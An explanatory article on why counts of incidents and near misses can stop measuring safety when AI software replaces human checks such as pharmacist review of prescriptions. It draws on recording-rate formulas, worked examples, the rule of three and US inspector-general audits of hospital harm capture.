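# Incident and near-miss counts as safety evidence after automation removes human checks

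## What incident and near-miss counts record

Incident reporting is the practice of asking people who do hazardous work to write down what goes wrong, including mistakes caught in time. Hospitals, airlines, air traffic services and software companies all do it in some form. Most of them also count the reports, and managers and regulators treat the total, or its trend, as a sign of how safe the work is. Many of the reports come from people whose job includes checking somebody else's work. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over some of that checking, people can end up filing far fewer reports for reasons that have little to do with safety, so anyone who relies on the total has to decide whether it is still evidence of safety.

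When a doctor orders ten times the intended dose of an antibiotic, the hospital pharmacist who reviews the prescription can phone the doctor, correct the order and file a report before the ward receives the drug. *Description of pharmacists’ reported interventions to prevent prescribing errors* found that pharmacists at one hospital in Riyadh recorded 2,564 such interventions in six months of 2017, and that the most common error was a wrong dose (54.3%). If a hospital hands this review to software, the monthly count of reported wrong doses could fall to zero because doctors are making fewer mistakes, because the software corrects the doses without producing a report, or because it lets them through.

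### From error to count

An error here is a wrong action or output, whether or not anyone notices it. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* reproduces a similar definition from the World Health Organization: a planned action that someone fails to complete as intended, or a wrong plan. Neither definition requires that the error cause harm or that anyone notice it. The number of errors depends partly on exposure, which is the number of opportunities for error, such as orders, flights, code changes or conversations. A hospital that writes twice as many prescriptions will probably write more wrong ones, even if its doctors are just as careful.

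The error then reaches a check, which is any human or automated step meant to find errors before they take effect. For example, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines among the things a pharmacist considers, along with the drug's dose, route, frequency and duration. An error the check misses is an escape. The catch rate is the share of errors reaching the check that it finds.

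Catch rates are hard to know because the denominator includes errors that nobody found. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested MEDIC, a system at Amazon Pharmacy. MEDIC uses a language model (software that processes text) to turn a prescriber's shorthand into plain directions for the patient, and it also flags mismatches when a technician types the directions in. In an offline test, it flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors, all of which pharmacists had already caught and sent back. That figure is not a full catch rate, because the test did not include errors that pharmacists had missed. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a Saudi study of children's clinics, similarly acknowledges that it may have underestimated the number of errors because it relied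 on those that pharmacists detected.

Somebody also has to recognise the thing as an error, which is less automatic than it sounds. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario. One nurse educator described what happens when a doctor writes an order in the wrong patient's chart: the nurses ring up, the doctor rewrites it in the right chart, and nobody thinks of this as a near miss, because they had the chance to fix it. Yet it fits the usual meaning exactly. A near miss is an error that somebody caught, or that was harmless by luck, before it did damage. (The Canadian Patient Safety Institute draws the line more tightly. Under its scheme a near miss never reaches the patient, and an error that reaches the patient without discernible harm is a "no-harm incident". In aviation, a near miss can also mean two aircraft passing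 too close.)

An incident is an event that someone recognised as harmful or unsafe and recorded. A dosing error that escapes the checks can still be discovered later, if a patient falls ill and a doctor traces the illness to the dose. Many such errors are never recognised and recorded. The effects of a modest overdose in a very sick patient can look like the sickness, and Nuckols (2011) observes in *Incident Reporting* that hospital staff often do not realise that an error has occurred.

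The recording rate is the share of noticed errors or harms that end up in the count, and in hospitals it appears to be low. Nuckols lists the reasons staff give for not reporting: reporting takes time, the report might surface in a performance review or a lawsuit, it is unclear what to report, and the hospital may do nothing with it. Some errors probably also went unrecorded in US air traffic control. *Incident Reporting Systems* (Mills, 2013) describes how controllers could be punished for errors they reported, while the managers of their facilities earned raises and bonuses for reducing the yearly number of errors.

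Last, an organization sorts the reports and decides which to count. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. Reports about accidents go to accident investigators instead, so the database contains few or no accident reports.

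### Stopping errors and reporting them

The pharmacist in the opening example stopped the wrong dose and reported it. Most of the staff whom Hewitt and Chreim interviewed, however, preferred to fix a problem and forget it. A nurse said that if staff had to report every wrong bag of fluid they picked up and put back, they would be overwhelmed with paperwork. A junior doctor recalled a patient who had received short-acting insulin instead of long-acting. The team noticed early, checked the patient's blood sugar, found it fine, and saw nothing to report. Another nurse did think that a prescription for a hundred times the right dose should be reported, even though nobody had given the drug. These interviews come from one department, so we cannot tell from them how often staff report, but they do show that staff can stop an error without recording it.

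Automation can widen the gap between the errors that are caught and those that are reported. A hospital that buys checking software will specify which orders the software should block, but it could easily neglect to decide whether a blocked order should also generate a report.

Automation can also raise the count, because software can log everything it blocks. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, rules release certain drug orders without a pharmacist's review. Babcock and Nelson, in *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*, counted 401 alerts that stopped an automatic release in September 2021, 187 of them for possible allergies. Pharmacists probably would not have filed 401 reports by hand. But not every alert is a near miss, since some concern orders that the doctor intended and that were right for the patient. The log also includes only what the rules were written to match. A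 hospital that switches from counting reports to counting alerts therefore cannot treat the two sets of figures as one continuous series.

The effect on the count depends on what the automation replaces. At Vanderbilt, simple rules take over checking. More recent work, such as *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tries language models as an aid to the same task. Babcock and Nelson cite a 2019 survey in which about 62% of hospitals had some form of automatic verification. To see whether Vanderbilt's rules had released orders for the wrong patient, they looked for orders that someone had withdrawn and entered again, and found none. This is mildly reassuring at best, because someone has to notice a mistake before withdrawing the order, and Babcock and Nelson's estimate of time saved includes only 16 doses.

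Elsewhere, AI does the work and nobody checks it at the time. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a pilot programme in Utah that lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions with no clinician involved in real time. A doctor handling the renewal might have noticed that the patient's kidneys had worsened, and might have reported it. According to Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), pharmacists still provide a later check when they dispense the drug.

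The loss of a human check is hardest to spot when a person stays in place but only approves, because the check still exists on paper. Amazon's trial of MEDIC shows the difficulty, although it was only a partial example because technicians could edit the suggested directions and pharmacists verified the result. Technicians adopted 28.5% more suggestions than under the previous software and made 44.3% fewer edits to the ones they adopted. Either better suggestions or less careful reading by technicians would produce both changes. Near misses, meaning the directions that pharmacists sent back for correction, fell by 33%. Because pharmacists were still checking, this favours the view that the suggestions had improved, but it does not prove it, since the count would also have fallen if pharmacists had come to trust the directions and skim them. Pais and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a before-and-after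 comparison, and they had no direct feedback from patients.

### Why organisations count near misses

Safety managers count near misses mainly because serious accidents are too rare to learn from alone. A hospital ward may go years without a fatal drug error, so a manager who waits for one will have little to work with. Near misses are far more frequent, and they give early warning "at no cost to the patient" (*Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*).

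In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 events with no injury. Safety professionals have drawn this ratio as a triangle ever since, with major injuries at the top. The triangle is associated with two claims, that the ratio is roughly constant and that small and large accidents share causes. If both were true, a manager could infer the risk of major injuries by counting the smaller events.

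Critics have disputed both claims. Yorio and Moore (2018) review the dispute in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Fred Manuele argued that deaths often occur with no warning in the record of minor events, so reducing minor events does not necessarily reduce deaths in proportion. Rebbitt noted that Heinrich's original data are unavailable, so nobody can confirm or refute the ratio. Taxis and colleagues looked for a fixed ratio in healthcare and found none. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* includes the further criticism that Heinrich used accident reports completed by supervisors, so his ratio compared only what they had chosen to record.

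Yorio and Moore then used data from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, and found that they did. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional reportable event without injury raised them by 8%. Much of this reflected exposure, because larger mines have more events of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of event, the increases fell to 37% and 2%, and two middle categories of injury no longer predicted deaths. Whether the results formed a triangle also depended on how they sorted injuries by severity. So small events do give some warning of large ones, at least in mining, but these results don't support a fixed ratio between them.

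There is also reason to be careful about applying the mining result to a pharmacy. US law requires mines to report specific events, such as unplanned roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. A roof fall is hard to overlook, but a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches is recorded only because a pharmacist was looking. Suppose Heinrich had been exactly right, and a hospital then installed software that halved the reports of harmless events and changed nothing else. The recorded ratio would drop from 300 to 1 to 150 to 1, and a manager who trusted the triangle would expect half as many serious injuries, even though the number of injuries would stay the same.

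### Learning and measuring

Reports can be used to learn what goes wrong and to measure how often it does. The trouble described so far affects the second use more than the first. Nuckols gives the example of a report revealing that two pre-filled syringes from the same manufacturer are easy to confuse. A hospital can act on that report at once, without knowing how many times the mix-up has happened. Measuring how often things go wrong requires counts that are comparable from one month to the next.

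Reporting practices that help people learn about a hazard can make report counts a worse measure of it. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, points out that airlines deliberately publicise a worrying problem so that more people will look for it and report it. This gives the airlines richer information about the hazard, but the resulting rise in reports is little evidence of whether the hazard is growing. The FAA similarly advises users of its voluntary reports that they may be very effective for identifying hazards, but that analysts should not generally use them to establish distributions or trends.

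Removing a human reviewer makes it somewhat harder to learn from mistakes, since a log entry rarely explains how a mistake happened as well as a witness can. Whether a count is valid evidence of safety is a separate question of measurement, and Macrae was already sceptical about that when people did all the checking. He wrote that reports of a problem may decline because staff have grown used to it, become tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it, and that one cannot tell from the reports alone whether any of these has happened or the problem has really lessened. These explanations all involve gradual changes in the habits of staff who are still doing the checks. When a hospital removes the reviewer, a whole category of reports can disappear on the day the software goes live.

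## What a falling count can and cannot show

A hospital that replaces its pharmacists' review with software can still count the near misses and incidents that staff record. If both counts have fallen, fewer patients may be coming to harm, but whether they are depends on several rates that the hospital does not learn from its reports. Writing each count as a product of those rates shows which of them could have produced the fall.

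### The two formulas

Let N be the number of cases that reach the check in a year (drug orders, say) and e the error rate, meaning the share of those cases that contain an error. The catch rate is c, and r is the recording rate for the errors that the check catches. Then:

near misses counted = N × e × c × r

The remaining errors, N × e × (1 − c) of them, are escapes. Let h be the share of escapes that do harm, and s the share of those harms that somebody both recognises as the result of an error and records. Then:

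incidents counted = N × e × (1 − c) × h × s

The manager wants to know the number of harms, which is the second formula without the s. Neither count measures this number directly. The formulas are also slightly simplified, because they ignore reports of errors that never happened and escapes that were harmless by luck, which some hospitals also record as near misses.

Researchers can measure some of these rates by comparing a hospital's reports with their own review of its records, and the rates they find are low. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues) audited 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals and found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had detected 580 of them and filed incident reports on 25, so c was about 26% and r about 4%. The 26% may overstate the catch rate, because staff could have noticed some of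 the errors after the child had received the drug. Forty errors had harmed a child, and staff reported four of those, so s was 10%. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues) had earlier found similar rates at two teaching hospitals in Sydney, where staff detected 22% of the clinically important prescribing errors and reported 1.3%.

### One hospital, four checks

Suppose that a hospital writes 100,000 orders a year, that 1% of them contain an error, and that 10% of the errors missed by the check cause harm. The hospital then has 1,000 errors a year, whoever does the checking. Pharmacists catch 800 of them and record one in ten of those catches, which gives 80 recorded near misses. The other 200 errors cause 20 cases of harm, and staff recognise and record half of these, which gives 10 recorded incidents. These rates are more favourable than the Australian ones.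 The table compares the pharmacists with three AI checks that might replace them.

| Check | Catch rate (c) | Recording rate (r) | Harms recognised and recorded (s) | Near misses counted | Incidents counted | Real harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | 80% | 10% | 50% | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| AI check A | 60% | 2% | 20% | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| AI check B | 90% | 1 in 75 | 80% | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| AI check C | 95% | 100% | 50% | 950 | 2.5 | 5 |

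The manager sees near misses fall from 80 to 12 and incidents from 10 to 8 under either AI check, although the number of harms has doubled under check A and halved under check B. Both checks correct most of the errors they find without producing a report. Check A is worse than the pharmacists at finding errors, and staff recognise a smaller share of the harms that follow. Check B is better than the pharmacists, and in this case the hospital has moved them onto the wards, where they recognise most of the harm that still occurs.

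AI check C finds 95% of errors and logs every one. Near misses rise almost twelvefold while harms fall from 20 to 5, so a manager who treated near misses as a measure of danger would switch off the safest check in the table. Similarly, Westbrook and colleagues compared two Sydney hospitals and found that the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit. Two hospitals are a small sample, but they show that ranking hospitals by incident reports can reverse their order by error rate.

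The figures in the table are averages, and actual counts vary by chance. A hospital that averages 10 incidents a year will usually record somewhere between 4 and 17, so a drop from 10 to 8 would mean little even if nothing about the recording had changed. A drop from 80 near misses to 12 is too large to be due to chance.

### Why recognition can fall along with the catch rate

Under AI check A, harms double, but the incident count falls from 10 to 8 because s, the share of harms recognized, drops from 50% to 20%. Had s stayed at 50%, the count would have doubled to 20, and somebody would probably have asked why.

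s is likely to fall when a hospital removes reviewers, because the people who check orders are often the people who later work out what went wrong. A pharmacist who queried a dose on Monday may see the patient's kidney results on Wednesday and connect the two. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* draws on interviews in an Australian health district about errors connected with electronic medication systems. Interviewees described front-line clinicians as the main means of detection, with pharmacists noticing errors when they reviewed orders and nurses when they checked a drug before giving it. If the hospital removes the pharmacist's review, detection depends more on nurses, and some interviewees said nurses often found it difficult because they had to work out from the record what the doctor meant to prescribe.

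How far s falls will differ between hospitals, and s may not fall at all. Software that keeps a searchable record of every order it passed could make it easier to trace a harm back to a dose.

The example also holds h and e fixed, which favors the automated checks. Suppose AI check B, with its 90% catch rate, is good at spotting duplicate orders but poor at spotting tenfold overdoses. If 30% of its escapes did harm instead of 10%, there would be 30 harms a year, more than under the pharmacists, even though only half as many errors got through. Doctors might also write orders less carefully once they believe software will correct them, which would raise e.

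### Why more counts of the same kind do not help

The manager in the example knows N and the two counts, which leaves five unknown rates and only two equations. Eight recorded incidents could come from 8 harms if staff record all of them, from 80 if they record a tenth, or from 400 if they record one in fifty.

Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, and a larger sample does not solve it. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) sets out the standard version. Suppose that the true number of events in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with an average of λ, and that victims or witnesses report each event with probability p. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ × p. A campus that averages 20 assaults a year with 50% reporting will therefore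 produce the same pattern of yearly counts as a campus that averages 1,000 with 1% reporting, and no analysis of the counts can tell them apart. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a similar result for incidents that residents report to a city, where the number of observed incidents does not determine the reporting rate.

A long series of monthly counts is generally no better than a single total for telling whether incidents fell or fewer were reported. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) found that models of infectious disease counts with quite different reporting probabilities could fit the same series almost equally well.

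Adding the software's start date to the model does not solve the problem either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) describes a method that estimates true counts and under-reporting together. The method cannot determine by itself whether a variable affects the number of events or the chance of recording them, so the analyst has to supply that information from elsewhere. If a hospital entered "AI check in use" as a variable, the model would show that counts were lower with the check in use, but not whether the software prevented errors or prevented reports.

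Studies that overcome this difficulty use evidence from outside the counts. The campus study used external information about both how often assaults occurred and how often they were reported. A hospital can audit a random sample of orders to estimate c and s.

Without such evidence, a count still gives a lower limit on harm. If staff recorded 8 genuine incidents, at least 8 patients came to harm. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) shows this formally for drug side effects, where the number of reports divided by the number of people exposed gives a lower limit on the risk. That limit can be far below the actual risk. In Finland, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the influenza vaccine Pandemrix in 2009 and 2010. By mid-August 2010 the authorities had one report of narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in that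 group, which gives a lower limit of about 1.5 cases per million. An epidemiological study found 46 cases, or about 67 per million.

Caster and colleagues also derive an upper limit, the share of all reports on a drug that mention the side effect. It holds if people report that side effect at least as fully as other side effects and if each exposure leads, on average, to no more than one bout of ill health. For Finland the upper limit was 1 report in 177, or about 5,600 per million. The true figure lay between the limits, but the upper one is nearly 4,000 times the lower. A regulator could use limits that far apart to rule out an enormous risk, but they would not help a manager who wants to know whether harm has doubled or halved.

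Partial knowledge of the recording rate narrows the range. Caster and colleagues note that an analyst who is sure the rate is below some limit can divide the count by that limit to get a higher minimum for the true number. In the hospital example, a manager who was certain that staff record at most half of all harms would know that 8 incidents mean at least 16 harms, leaving luck aside. That would rule out AI check B, which requires staff to record 80%.

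### When a fall in the count does mean a fall in harm

Dividing the incident formula for one year by the formula for another gives a condition that a manager can use:

harms after ÷ harms before = (incidents after ÷ incidents before) × (s before ÷ s after)

Harm has fallen only if s has fallen by a smaller proportion than the count, or has not fallen. In the example, the count fell by a fifth, from 10 to 8. Staff recognised and recorded 50% of harms before the change, so harm fell if they now record more than 40% and rose if they record less. The manager may not know s exactly but may be able to judge whether it is above 40%.

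A large fall in recorded incidents is better evidence of improved safety than a small one. If the count dropped from 100 to 10 with no real improvement, the share of incidents that people recognized would have to have fallen tenfold. That is hard to believe for deaths on the operating table but quite possible for mild overdoses, which can be mistaken for symptoms of the patient's illness.

Inferring a fall in harm from near misses requires stronger assumptions. A fall in near misses implies an equal fall in harm if N, c, r and h have all stayed the same, so that only the error rate can have changed. Replacing the reviewer changes c and r directly. The old r described the habits of pharmacists who no longer do the job, and there is no reason to expect the software's r to be close to it.

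Comparing the two counts can at least rule out a wrong explanation. For example, the fall cannot be due only to doctors learning from the software's warnings and making fewer errors, as its vendor might claim. If only e had changed, both counts would have dropped in the same proportion. Near misses fell by 85%, so incidents should have fallen from 10 to about 1.5, and recording 8 by chance would be very unlikely. The counts are consistent with either AI check A or AI check B, so they do not identify the rest of the explanation.

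### When nobody has recorded an incident

Sometimes the count falls to zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single complication. They recommend a formula they credit to Hanley, which others call the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, as long as n is more than about 30.

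The rule follows from a short calculation. If each case has probability p of producing the event, the chance of no events in n cases is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate. The chance drops to 5% when np reaches about 3, so any p above 3/n would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, there have been no cardiac arrests or other adverse events. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%. Without monitors, some events are also harder to detect. Staff will still notice a cardiac arrest, but they could miss a brief disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so the zero is better evidence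 about arrests than about milder events.

The rule of three assumes that every event is noticed and recorded. If staff record only a share s of harms, the chance that a given case produces a recorded incident is p × s, and the upper limit becomes 3/(n × s). For a hospital with 100,000 orders and no recorded incidents, the limit is 3 harms per 100,000 orders if recording is perfect and 15 if s is 20%, as under AI check A. Because 15 is below the 20 under pharmacist checks, a year with no recorded incidents would be some evidence of improvement even with poor recording. If s is 10%, as Li and colleagues found, the limit is 30, and the hospital could not rule out an increase. Their estimate was based on only 40 harmful errors, and its confidence interval extended down to 4%, which would raise the limit to 75.

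Besides auditing prescriptions, Li and colleagues watched staff give 5,137 doses, and no errors in those doses led to incident reports. A manager who applied the rule of three to that zero would conclude that the true risk was no more than about three harmful errors in that many doses, but the observers had counted 144. With s at zero, the corrected limit is infinite, meaning that a lack of reports is no evidence of low risk when staff never report errors.

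The drug safety literature recommends the same precaution. Before applying the rule of three to a claim of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance tells companies to assign its frequency by applying the rule to the number of patients studied. The guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports. Investigators ask trial patients about their symptoms, whereas a voluntary report depends on somebody deciding to write one.

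Veterinary scientists have developed the idea furthest, because countries want to declare their cattle free of an infection based on negative tests. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual approach. Scientists assume that the infection is present at some low level, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely their testing would be to miss it. They accept that the country is free of the infection only if that probability is small. The calculation allows for tests that miss infected animals, as does every formula for this purpose in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*.

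A hospital could use the same method, with the pharmacists' old rate of 20 harms per 100,000 orders as the level to rule out. Suppose again that s is 20%. In the first 10,000 orders after the change, the old rate would produce an average of 2 harms and 0.4 recorded incidents, and the hospital would record none 67% of the time. It should therefore expect a clean record at that stage even if nothing had improved. After 100,000 orders at the old rate, the chance of recording none would be about 2%.

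A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses, and so measures how much a count of zero should shift belief between them. Suppose the true rate of harm is either 1 or 5 in 10,000, and 10,000 cases have passed without a recorded incident. If staff record every harm, the chance of a zero is 37% at the lower rate and 0.7% at the higher one. The ratio is about 55, so a manager who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be 98% confident in the lower one.

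If staff record only 10% of harms, the expected number of recorded incidents falls from 1 to 0.1 at the lower rate and from 5 to 0.5 at the higher. The chance of recording zero incidents is then 90% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher, a ratio of about 1.5. A manager who was 50% confident in the lower rate before seeing a zero should be 60% confident afterward. To get back to the ratio of 55 that full recording would give, the hospital would need ten times as many cases, 100,000 in all, and would need to know that the recording rate was not below 10%.

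### Do trends survive a constant bias?

People who work with incomplete counts reasonably argue that the trend is still informative even though the level is unreliable, since a bias that stays the same affects every year equally. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make this argument for public databases of harm involving AI. They accept that raw counts mix the tendency to report, the amount of use and the harm per use, but they recommend comparing periods, provided the method of measurement stays fixed.

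The reply is correct on its own terms. In the formula for comparing two years, s before and s after cancel if they are equal, however small they are. A hospital that has recorded 2% of harms every year for a decade can take a halving of its count to mean that harm has halved, provided the numbers are large enough to rule out chance.

Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, used simulated COVID-19 epidemics to test whether confirmed cases alone are enough to estimate the reproductive number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. In their base case, only 10% of true cases were tested. When that share stayed constant, estimates of the reproductive number at the start of the epidemic were unbiased. When the testing criteria changed abruptly, estimates over time were off by up to a factor of two. Gradual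 changes in the share of cases detected caused smaller errors.

Replacing a human check is an abrupt change of this kind, and it coincides with the event the manager wants to evaluate. The epidemiologists' error was temporary, because the reproductive number compares recent cases with those from a few days earlier, and both sets soon came from after the change. But the hospital's error persists as long as the manager compares the current year with the last year of human review, because that comparison always spans the change.

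Researchers who run before-and-after studies call the problem instrumentation, meaning that the method of measurement changes during the study. The plan for one such study, *Evaluation of a clinical decision support tool for osteoporosis disease management*, is to guard against it by keeping the databases, recording systems and observers the same throughout. A hospital cannot keep its observers the same when it is replacing them with automation.

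The bias may also never have been constant. In *Improving the Value of Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, Pronovost, Morlock and colleagues argue that reporting bias in hospitals varies over time, between clinical areas and with the type of event, and that nobody should use such reports to measure rates or progress. Johns Hopkins Hospital received about 11,000 reports in the first year of its system and about 14,000 in the second. The rise could reflect staff getting used to the system as easily as any change in safety. Pronovost and colleagues think this variation inevitably hides any real change in safety, which seems too strong for very large changes in events that are hard to overlook. For example, a tenfold fall in recorded deaths during surgery would be hard to explain by changes in reporting habits.

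Even where the bias is constant, analysts can be overconfident about the trend. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* that the usual confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from observing only some cases, so an estimate can be right on average and still look more precise than it is.

The constant-bias argument applies again once the new check has settled in. A hospital can compare its second year of automated checking with its first, so long as the software, the logging rules and the staff who recognise harm have all stayed the same. In practice, a vendor may update the software several times a year, and each update can change both the catch rate and what the system logs. The first months after the change will also look safer than they were if harms that a pharmacist used to recognise within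 days now come to light only when a patient complains months later. Pitzer and colleagues found that a change in reporting delay was probably the hardest bias to detect, because their main warning sign, the share of positive tests, stayed roughly the same.

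## Finding out how much a count depends on who is looking: hospitals

To tell whether fewer recorded incidents mean less harm, a hospital needs to know what share of harms its staff recorded before and after the change. It can estimate that share by searching a sample of patients' records for harm far more thoroughly than usual and checking how many of the harms were already in the count. If the count missed most of them, it is probably a detection-dependent measure, meaning that it changes with the effort or skill of looking, even if the number of errors stays the same.

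### Checking the count against medical records

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which oversees federal health programmes, has run this test twice, each time on a random sample of hospital patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers picked out 420 cases with a sign of possible harm, such as a diagnosis that was not present at admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read those patients' records and identified 302 harms. The inspectors described each harm to the hospital and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 of the harms, and their systems had captured 40 of those.

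HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeats the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018.

| | Patients leaving in October 2008 | Patients leaving in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harms found by record review | 302 | 299 |
| Harms that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
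| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |

Harm here means harm from medical care, whether or not anyone made an error. The s in the earlier formulas covered only harms from missed errors, so these capture rates are not quite the same quantity.

In the 2008 sample, staff had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 harms connected with catheters, and only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood-thinning drugs. Severity made no significant difference to reporting in either study. Whether the harm looks like an accident seems to matter more. A fall happens at a definite moment, while a fatal bleed in a patient on blood thinners can look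 like a known risk of the treatment. A manager who trusts a count of "serious" incidents because they are serious should therefore check which kinds of harm it includes.

The reasons hospitals gave for missing harms in 2018 support the same conclusion. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Staff could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, and 16% were events the hospital did not normally record. Hospitals said their systems should have captured only 8% of the missed events. Reminding staff to file more reports would probably do little to capture the others.

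Hospitals also define reportable events differently. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that several hospitals required a report only when an event led to serious injury or death. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harms and other hospitals 46%, so ranking hospitals by recorded harm would make teaching hospitals look safer than they are.

Government agencies learn of even fewer harms. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured harms to an outside body, but hospitals had reported 5. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

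### Has capture improved?

Maxwell, the deputy inspector general in charge of these evaluations, compares the 49% with the earlier 86% and writes that the change "suggests improvement". HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a summary of the office's work, says more cautiously that hospitals "may have improved", but also describes the results as similar to those of more than a decade ago.

The caution is justified because the later study has a category of unclear cases, which the earlier one did not. If hospitals missed all of those, they missed 65% of harms rather than 49%.

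The wider definition of capture probably matters more. In the earlier study, an event counted as captured only if it was in an incident reporting system, either a general one or a specialised one such as an infection log. The later study also accepted other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often flagged the 94 captured events through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Without the events flagged by record review, about 43 remain, or 16% of the 266, little more than the 14% of ten years earlier. The calculation is rough, because staff may also have reported some of the events flagged by record review, and because the 43 still include monitoring alerts. But staff may have reported harm about as rarely as before, and hospitals may have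 found more of it because they had added other ways of looking.

Other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. The inspectors asked hospitals about the 2008 events after two years and about the 2018 events after roughly five, by which time some hospitals may have lost track of what they had recorded. The capture rates also come from the same two samples whose rates of harm (27% of patients and 25%) the inspector general warns against comparing directly, because its methods and the Medicare population had changed.

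A hospital that wants to compare capture before and after it automates a check should therefore fix the definition of capture in advance and give the same reviewers the same instructions both times. To tell reliably whether staff still recorded 50% of harms or only 40%, the break-even point in the earlier example, it would also need to find nearly 400 harms in each period. Maxwell's sample contained about 39 harms per 100 patients, so around 1,000 patients per period would be enough. Harms from drug orders are much rarer. At the example's rate of 20 per 100,000 orders, the reviewers would have to review almost two million orders per period. For harms that rare, it is more practical to audit errors, as Li and colleagues did in Australia, although an audit of errors measures the catch rate and not how well staff recognise harm.

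Record review also misses some harms, since doctors can find only those that left a trace in the notes. Combining it with staff reports gives an estimate of the harms that both missed, as a later section describes.

### Blood clots and the number of scans

Researchers can also test a count without a new search, by comparing it with a measure of how hard people looked. The best-known example is blood clots after surgery. A clot can form in a leg vein and travel to the lungs, where it may be fatal. Doctors usually confirm a clot with an ultrasound or CT scan. In the United States, the rate of clots after surgery is a published measure of hospital quality.

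Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, suspected that the measure made hospitals look better if they did not look for clots. They checked for three patterns that would suggest this might be so, and found all of them: hospitals that gave more preventive treatment did not record fewer clots, hospitals with more signs of quality recorded more clots, and recorded clots rose with the number of scans. Hospitals in the top quarter for signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those in the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8).

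The association with scanning was stronger. Bilimoria and colleagues used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. Per 1,000 discharges, the lowest group averaged 32 scans and 5.0 recorded clots, and the highest averaged 167 scans and 13.5 clots. This is surveillance bias, in which those who look harder find more and so appear less safe. Additional scans also seem to have found clots less often. The lowest group recorded about 16 clots per 100 scans, and the highest group recorded only about 6 more for each additional 100 scans, as one would expect if doctors everywhere scan the most obvious cases and some also scan less obvious ones.

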